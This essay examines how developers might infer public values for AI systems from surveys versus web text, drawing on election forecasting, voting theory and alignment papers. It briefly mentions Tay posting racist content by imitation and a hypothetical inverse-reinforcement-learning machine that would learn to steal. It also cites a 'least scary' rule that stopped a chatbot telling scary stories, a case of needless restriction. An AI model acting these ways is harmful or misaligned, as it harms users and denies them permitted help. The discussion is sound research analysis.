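Nobody opposed truthfulness, but people meant different things by it. Most just wanted facts. Some wanted all sides of a question so they could decide for themselves, some wanted reliable sources or expert consensus, and others wanted the truth even when it was unpopular or politically incorrect. These wishes can conflict. On a question such as vaccine safety, a model can't follow the experts and also give every side equal weight. A vote on "the AI should be truthful" would have passed easily without showing these differences.

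The percentages are approximate. Two people who coded the same answers had an agreement score of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The answers averaged 40 words, so people wrote what came to mind first, and someone who left out truthfulness may have taken it for granted. The question also suggested that an AI might behave differently in professional work and in storytelling, and many answers repeated that distinction.

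Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked 50 of the conversations. Twelve answers made factual claims, and nine of them contained errors. In two cases, the user had chosen the answer with the most mistakes. They argue that training on such choices could make models less truthful. Two cases are weak evidence for that, though the effect is plausible where users can't recognise an error.

### Combining people who disagree

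Even a perfect sample leaves the choice of how to combine its answers. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies voting theory to this problem. Suppose people rank three ways of responding to the request for roast lamb:

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Give the recipe | Add a note on objections | Ask the user first |
| 45% | Add a note on objections | Ask the user first | Give the recipe |
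| 25% | Ask the user first | Give the recipe | Add a note on objections |

If the option with the most first choices wins, the chatbot adds the note. If the option with the fewest first choices drops out and its supporters' votes go to their second choices, giving the recipe wins by 55% to 45%. Yet 70% of people would rather the chatbot asked first than simply gave the recipe.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can always meet four modest conditions. The group's ranking must not contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. It must respect unanimous preferences, its order for any two options must depend only on how people rank those two, and no single person may dictate the result. Mishra concludes that no one model can be democratically aligned with everybody. The more useful lesson for designers is that every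 such rule involves a trade-off, which supports Mishra's recommendation that developers publish the rule they use.

PRISM shows how much it can matter who is asked. The model that Americans chose most often won only 45% of the time against three others picked at random. Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting 100 people choose a model for everyone. When all 100 were white, average satisfaction across the population was no worse than with a representative group, but people who were not white were worse off. An average taken from a survey or a web corpus can hide such a loss.

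### Cost, coverage and error

Asking people directly costs far more per person than reading posts. PRISM paid participants £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes, or £10.50 each, while Cerina and Duch's labelled Twitter users cost about a cent each. But paying all 1,500 PRISM participants comes to about £16,000 before fees, which is little for a company that trains large models, so cost is a weak reason for it to infer views from text when it could ask.

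No survey can ask about everything a chatbot might face, but it doesn't need to put every question to every person. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, treats each answer as one person's view on one issue and works out how many answers are enough to choose a policy for all issues. For yes/no issues, the number depends on how flexible the possible policies are and on the accuracy required, not on the size of the population. Halving the error takes slightly more than four times as many answers. The result assumes that people are sampled at random and that issues are drawn in proportion to their importance. Volunteers from Prolific don't meet the first condition, and prompts chosen by a company are unlikely to meet the second.

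Surveys contain errors too, but researchers can design them to reveal some of those errors. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment about regulation, respondents chose between pairs of proposals and picked the first one listed 55.8% of the time. The design balanced the proposals' features between first and second place, so this habit did not bias the estimates of which features people liked. Researchers cannot rearrange web text in this way. They can also detect a skewed survey sample by asking respondents how they voted and comparing the answers with the official count. Neither check shows whether people who refuse surveys hold different views from similar people who answer, and there is no official count of how the public wants a chatbot to behave.

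Web text is more useful for finding survey questions than for estimating the answers. Delphi's developers took situations from Reddit and paid people to judge them, and a developer could do the same with a random sample of the population. The percentages would then come from the sample, so it would matter much less that vegans post more than other people. Forum arguments could also show that "truthful" has several meanings, which a survey could offer as separate answers.

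Web text leaves out issues that nobody writes about. An open-ended survey question can reveal some of them, but only those that respondents think of. In PRISM, just 2% of participants asked for privacy, though many more would probably have chosen it from a list.

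## What the election cases imply for value inference, and where they do not apply

Developers who use web text to infer people's values, and not just to get ideas for survey questions, will face most of the errors that spoiled the Twitter forecasts. Some of these errors matter less for values than for votes, and others matter more.

### Five errors and their counterparts

| Forecasting error | Counterpart in value inference | Evidence for the counterpart | Correction |
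|---|---|---|---|
| Self-selection: McCain's supporters tweeted less or kept quiet about politics | People write about conflicts and causes, and seldom about views that seem obvious or shameful | Indirect for values; strong for votes and vaccination, where official counts exist | Partial. Weighting needs the writers' traits, usually needs a survey to set the overall level, and can't recover views that nobody posts |
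| Vocal minority: 1% of accounts wrote 29.5% of the Massachusetts tweets | A few sites and users supply much of the text | Strong that the text is concentrated, weak that heavy writers hold different values | Good where analysts can identify authors and count each one once, poor for a web corpus |
| Bots: nine accounts spread a smear against Coakley | Language models write web pages and pose as commenters | Strong that such text exists, weak on how far it shifts the opinions in a corpus | Partial. Analysts can use text from before 2022, or adjust for a detector's known error rates |
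| Measurement error: software marked 40% of the attacks on Coakley as positive | Readers and classifiers disagree about which values a post expresses | Strong | Partial. Asking the writers about their values reveals the error but takes a survey |
| Publication bias: researchers chose dates and parties after the election | Researchers choose among many models, prompts and benchmarks | Moderate. In one case, 252 simulations of the same people gave correlations from −0.40 to 0.78 | Good. Teams can publish estimates before a survey reports its results |

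Correcting only one of these errors can make an estimate worse, as careful hand-labelling did in Massachusetts. A better classifier of values could have the same effect. It would measure the posters' views more accurately, but an analyst with no independent figure to check the estimate against might mistake this for a more accurate measure of the public's views.

Publication bias is the easiest of the five to fix, because some surveys of moral opinion are repeated. Pew Research Center's *Americans especially likely to view fellow citizens as morally bad* (2026) covers nine behaviours in 25 countries, and Pew had asked about several of them in 22 of those countries in 2013. A team with a method for inferring values from text could publish its estimates before the next round, and anyone could then compare them with the survey results.

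### When nearly everyone agrees

The comparison with elections may be too pessimistic. A few percentage points often decide elections, but many norms have near-unanimous support, and Meng's identity implies that such opinions are easier to estimate. The identity gives the error as ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ, where ρ is the correlation between holding a view and being in the data, f is the share of the population in the data, and σ is the spread of opinion. For a yes/no question on which a share p agree, σ is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when p is 50% and about 0.1 when p is 99%. At the same correlation and sampling fraction, the error is therefore about a fifth as large at 99% agreement as at 50%.

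With a ρ of 0.005 and 1% of the population in the data, the error on an evenly split question is 2.5 points, which can easily reverse the predicted winner of an election. On a norm that 99% accept, the error is 0.5 points, which makes agreement look like 98.5%.

The correlation may differ between the two questions, however, because it depends partly on how opinion divides. Meng shows that for a yes/no question

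ρ = Δ × √(p(1 − p) / (f(1 − f)))

where Δ is the share of one side who are in the data minus the share of the other side who are. Putting this into the identity gives

error = Δ × p(1 − p) / f

If Δ stays the same, the error at 99% agreement is about one twenty-fifth of the error at 50%, which further strengthens the optimistic case.

But there is little reason for Δ to stay the same, since people who reject a common rule may write about little else. Suppose that dissenters make up a share q of the population and are k times as likely to post as everyone else. Their share of the people posting is then

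kq / (kq + 1 − q)

| Dissenters' likelihood of posting, relative to others | Error if 50% dissent | Error if 1% dissent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 2.4 points | 0.1 points |
| 4 times | 30 points | 2.9 points |
| 28 times | 47 points | 21 points |
| 99 times | 49 points | 49 points |

If self-selection explained the whole gap between the 4% of Americans who object to eating meat and the 54% of "vegan" tweets that software marked as positive, the ratio would have to be 28. Some of those tweets were advertisements or expressed no moral view, so self-selection doesn't explain the whole gap, but the ratio for a heated subject could plausibly be well above 4.

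Even so, a norm that 99% of people accept keeps its majority among posters until dissenters are 99 times as likely to post as supporters. Web text can therefore be a good guide to which norms nearly everyone accepts, even where it badly misstates how many people reject them. Knowing these norms is useful because a robot sent to a pharmacy needs to know that customers pay, and it would need thousands of similarly ordinary facts before it met a moral controversy.

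How much this helps depends on how many of the important questions are near-unanimous. Pew's 25-country table has 224 national figures for the share of adults who call a behaviour morally unacceptable. The share is at least 90% or at most 10% in 40 of them, and between 30% and 70% in 92. Pew chose behaviours that people argue about and did not ask about murder, so these counts can't be generalized to all norms. They do cover the kind of question for which a designer is likely to want an estimate.

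Language models also seem to struggle mainly with contested questions. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) took 1,618 dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole?" and had a model reword them so that other models would be less likely to recognise the forum. Each dilemma came with about 32 judgments by forum members. The researchers asked ten models for the same number of judgments and compared how often members and models called the behaviour acceptable. Pooling the models' answers gave the best match, with an average gap of 22 percentage points. The models did well where at least 90% of the members agreed, but the gap was about 30 points where they split evenly.

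The gap between the models' verdicts and the commenters' widens as the commenters disagree more, partly because of the familiar lack of variety in the models' answers. A model that always gives the majority verdict is 5 points off when the commenters split 95 to 5, and 45 points off when they split 55 to 45. The models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable". Even a perfect match would reflect only the views of the forum's commenters.

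Russo and colleagues remark that most people already know it is wrong to steal sweets from a toddler, and that people presumably want moral advice most in the grey areas. The forum's dilemmas ranged from even splits to near-unanimity in roughly equal numbers, so the grey areas are large. The consensus argument is a good reason to trust text about what everyone takes for granted, but it hardly applies to the questions people bring to a chatbot.

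### No election day

In another respect the comparison is too optimistic. Forecasters found out that they were wrong because officials counted the votes, and nobody counts values.

The vaccine surveys of 2021 are the best guide to what happens when there is no official count to check estimates against. Bradley and colleagues call the official record of doses a "rare external benchmark". Without it, someone comparing the three surveys could reasonably have trusted the largest, which was the least accurate. They also warn against assuming that a survey with a known bias on one question is sound on the others. A bias on any question shows that the sample as a whole is unrepresentative, and errors on the other questions may go unnoticed only because there is no benchmark for them.

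Surveys in Germany had the same problem on a larger scale. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compares 34 surveys with the official vaccination rate among people aged 18 to 59. Their errors ranged from 10.7 percentage points too low to 17.8 too high, with a median absolute error of 9.8 points. In 29 of the surveys, the error was too large to be explained by chance. Of those 29, 24 were too high, so averaging them would have produced an estimate that looked precise but was wrong.

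Checking the German surveys once would not have been enough either. The eight that began between February and June 2021 had a median error of only 2.6 points, and seven of them were too low. The later surveys were less accurate and mostly too high, so an analyst who measured the bias in spring and corrected for it in autumn would have made the estimates worse. The bias changed even though the surveys asked people a factual question they knew the answer to. A similar drift in an estimate of moral opinion from web text could go unnoticed for years.

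An analyst can try to correct the answers to one question with a benchmark for another. Since June 2021, one American panel has weighted its COVID-19 surveys so that the share vaccinated matches the official count, and Bradley and colleagues suggest using the measured bias in one answer to correct others. For values, an analyst could weight people who post so that their votes match an election result. That should help with estimating views on abortion, which divides the American parties, but it would do little for a question such as whether to lie to spare a friend's feelings. The analyst would have no way to tell how much bias remained.

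Surveys of moral opinion also go out of date. Pew Research Center reports that between 2013 and 2025, the share of Kenyans who called divorce morally wrong fell from 59% to 30%, while in India it rose from 53% to 65%. An election result describes a single day, but a corpus gathered over 20 years mixes people's current views with ones they no longer hold.

### Whose values count

Electoral law defines the target population of an election forecast, but no law defines whose values a chatbot should reflect. People disagree about whether it should reflect those of its users, its country of origin, the country where it is being used, or everyone its answers affect.

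The choice of population can matter more than any of the statistical errors. In Pew Research Center's survey, 5% of Germans and 96% of Nigerians call homosexuality morally unacceptable. Both countries are close to unanimous, so an estimate for either would benefit from the small σ. A corpus with equal numbers of Germans and Nigerians would put the figure at about 50%, which describes neither country. The same norm can therefore be near-unanimous or heavily contested, depending on which population the analyst chooses.

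Weighting by religion would not correct a pooled estimate. Among Muslims, 93% in Indonesia call abortion morally wrong, compared with a third in Israel. Among European Christians, the share ranges from 7% in Sweden to 40% in Spain. An analyst would need a separate cell for each religion within each country, and the web may have very little text for many of those cells.

### Estimates that change the text

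A system that acts on its estimate of people's values can change the evidence for its next estimate. Suppose 60% of people hold a view, and a language model always expresses the majority view. If machines write 24% of the pages on the subject and the rest reflect people's views in proportion, the view appears on about 70% of pages (0.76 × 60 + 24). If machines write half of the pages, it appears on 80%, although nobody has changed their mind. If the model instead expressed each view as often as people hold it, the figure would stay at 60%, so the distortion comes from machine-written text that always expresses the majority view.

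People also react to what others conclude from observing them, and may change their minds as a result. Rodemann and colleagues call this problem reflexivity. Training on human ratings usually assumes that people's preferences about answers stay fixed, yet the answers they have already seen may shape what they expect from the next one. Opinion polls can influence voters too, but the election result still exposes the polls' errors. Values have no equivalent test, so a prediction that moved opinion towards itself would look more and more accurate.

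### From what people do to what a machine should do

Even if a designer solved all of these problems and knew exactly what a population does and thinks, they would still have to take the third step and decide how the machine should act.

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) argue in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* that going straight from observation to action commits the naturalistic fallacy, which is drawing a conclusion about what ought to happen from premises that only describe what does happen. Their example is "Few people tell the truth, therefore not telling the truth is ethical", where the conclusion does not follow even if the premise is true. They call a system "mimetic" if it imitates what people do, choose or say, and "anchored" if its behaviour rests on values such as honesty or fairness that need no further justification.

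Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned by imitating the people who tweeted at it, and soon produced racist and misogynistic posts. A formal vote can also express unjust values, even when nobody disputes the count. Kim and colleagues give the example of Pennsylvania's constitutional convention of the 1830s, which voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote.

A defender of imitation can make the argument valid by adding the premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues accept the logic but reject the premise. They argue that most people cheat a little, so a machine that copied them would cheat too. They also argue that people don't want machines to have the values they observe in others. A Pew Research Center survey gives the second reason some support, since 53% of Americans described the morality of their fellow citizens as bad. However, the United States was the only one of the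 25 countries surveyed where more people said bad than good.

Stuart Russell's proposal is harder to dismiss, because its machines would try to satisfy people's preferences rather than copy their conduct. *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) examines the technique he suggests, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers from behaviour the rewards that would explain it. The paper gives the example of a shopper who wants a trinket worth $60 to her and priced at $30, with a penalty equivalent to $100 if she is caught stealing it. Buying leaves her $30 better off. Stealing is worth 60 − 100p dollars on average, where p is the chance of being caught, so she gains more by stealing than by buying if p is below 30%. A machine that learned from such shoppers and adopted the rewards it inferred would steal. One that also counted the shopkeeper's preferences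 might not, but its designer would have added a moral premise about whose preferences count.

Arnold and colleagues add that behaviour does not reveal intentions, reasons, norms or what someone would have done in other circumstances. One person may respond to a friend in pain by calling a nurse and another by holding the friend's hand, with both following the same norm. This objection is weaker for learning from text, because people often write down their reasons and what they would otherwise have done. But they also rationalise, and Kim and colleagues cite evidence that they do so especially after the event.

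### A hybrid of principles and observation

*Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) proposes a smaller role for observation. Under their proposal, ethical principles determine what would have to be true for an action to be right, and observation determines whether it is true. They call the statements to be checked "test propositions".

One of their principles is generalisation. People who act for certain reasons must be able to believe that everyone with the same reasons could act the same way. If C stands for the reasons and A for the action, agent a's plan passes only if

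◇ₐ P(∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

Here ◇ₐ means that a can rationally believe what follows, and P means that what follows is physically possible. So a must be able to rationally believe that everyone with these reasons could act on them while a's own reasons still held and a still acted. Suppose I steal a watch from an open display because I want it and can get away with it. If everyone with these reasons did so, the shop would lock up its watches and I could no longer get away with it, so the plan fails. A designer could check the factual part by asking shop owners how they would respond to widespread theft.

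The same test applies to an ambulance driver who uses the siren on every trip just to arrive sooner. If all ambulances did this and other drivers started ignoring sirens, the siren would no longer save time. Two other principles require that an action produce at least as much total welfare as any permitted alternative, and that it not interfere with other people's ethical plans without their consent.

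Popular opinion can also serve as a factual input. In some places, drivers pull out of side streets without waiting for a gap, and other drivers expect this and make room. Elsewhere, this could cause a crash. A self-driving car needs to know the local custom, but under this scheme it follows the custom because doing so is safe and other drivers have implicitly consented; popularity alone would not be enough. Kim and colleagues concede that a system can learn norms from observation without committing the fallacy, provided that independent principles then validate those norms.

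This hybrid divides the labour well and removes a logical error, but it leaves two difficulties. Somebody has to choose the principles, and Kim and colleagues say they do not try to defend theirs. Facts inferred from web text would also still be subject to sampling errors. If a developer judged driving customs from web text, complaints about drivers who cut in would probably outnumber remarks about drivers who made room, and the car would get the custom wrong.

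### The statistical case against learning from behaviour

Rodemann and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from statistics. They distinguish empirical alignment from alignment with stated principles, and "forward" methods, which developers apply before releasing a system, from "backward" methods, which adjust the system during or after release. They object only to methods that are both forward and empirical, because these build the sample's biases into the model, where nobody can later separate them from everything else it has learned.

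Studies of values in web text can also go wrong through selective inference, which means using the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it. A team would do this if it browsed a forum, decided that the forum's members cared most about loyalty, and then measured loyalty in the same posts. Unrecorded traits can mislead too. If religion drives an opinion but the data record only age, age can seem to matter more than it does.

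People's choices may be inconsistent. Most people agree that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z should prefer x to z, but in experiments they often break this rule, especially when there are many options. A system fitted to their choices would learn these inconsistencies. Rodemann and colleagues prefer a method that applies the rule while asking the questions. Once someone has chosen x over y and y over z, it records x over z without asking. This guarantees a consistent ranking, but the ranking can still be wrong, because a single careless answer also affects comparisons the person never made.

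Rodemann and colleagues' worked example is weaker than the argument it supports. They compare two ways of choosing words from GPT-2 XL, an old language model. One produced text that was statistically more like human writing (87.2 against 82.8 on a measure of similarity). The other scored higher on a measure of coherence and variety (89.7 against 82.2), and human judges found it more coherent 66% of the time. They take this as evidence for relying on stated principles over observed behaviour, but the judges' choices are observed behaviour too. The experiment shows that people like to read text that differs from an average sample of what people write. That is a useful warning about web text, but it doesn't show that principles can work without human feedback.

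They present two opposing views. One is that fitting a model to a particular group's preferences works well when the task is clear, as in summarising text, and can let a small model perform as well as a larger one. The other is that any alignment with humans may hold AI back. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go without human examples, beat an earlier version that had studied human games. Go, however, has rules that determine who won, and values are difficult because they have no such rule.

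Stated principles can also fail, as when a "least scary" rule stopped a chatbot from telling scary stories. Rodemann and colleagues recommend axioms that have broad social consensus, but checking for that consensus requires observing the public.

### Recording the reasons behind a value

Principles and opinion counts both leave out why people hold a view. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT each matched the majority verdict of human annotators on 88–89% of ethical cases, but models and people often chose different moral grounds for the same verdict. The study measures overlap as the number of grounds both chose divided by the number either chose. If a person picks honesty and promise-keeping and a model picks honesty, fairness and harm, they share one of four grounds, an overlap of 0.25. For cases about duties, the average overlap between models and people was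 0.235. Some of the low overlap reflects disagreement among the people, who were less uniform than the models. Still, people who want nursing homes open for different reasons may disagree on the next question, and a system that learned only their verdict could not predict how they would differ.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers need "thick models of value", which record how values connect to reasons, practices and one another. In its view, preferences record too little. Someone who puts career before relationships looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her family, and compulsive scrolling looks like enjoyment. Plain text has the opposite fault, because anything can be written down as a value. "Family Values" may express a considered position or just loyalty to a political side. When a chatbot suggests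 a value and the user accepts it, the transcript may not show whose idea it was.

Their main example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method from earlier work by Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a good response, and keeps only the considerations they value for their own sake. Participants then judge whether a person who moved from one value to another in that situation would become wiser. These judgments form a graph, which software uses to pick the values that participants consider wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

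That is an impressive level of acceptance on a subject like abortion, but the method may achieve it partly by changing the question. Some participants began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" and ended by valuing the chance to consult trusted mentors. More people can agree with the second answer, but it no longer includes the belief that abortion is wrong. These participants may have found a deeper value through reflection, or they may have followed the interviewer's lead. The interviewer is a language model, so the worry about suggested values that Edelman and colleagues raise against plain text applies to this method too. They describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

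An interviewer can at least ask a person what she meant, but an analyst reading a ten-year-old blog post has to guess her reasons from the words. Epstein and colleagues' raters agreed very little even about which values a post expressed. A thick model built from web text would require far more of these guesses than a simple count of opinions, because it has to get people's reasons right as well as their views.
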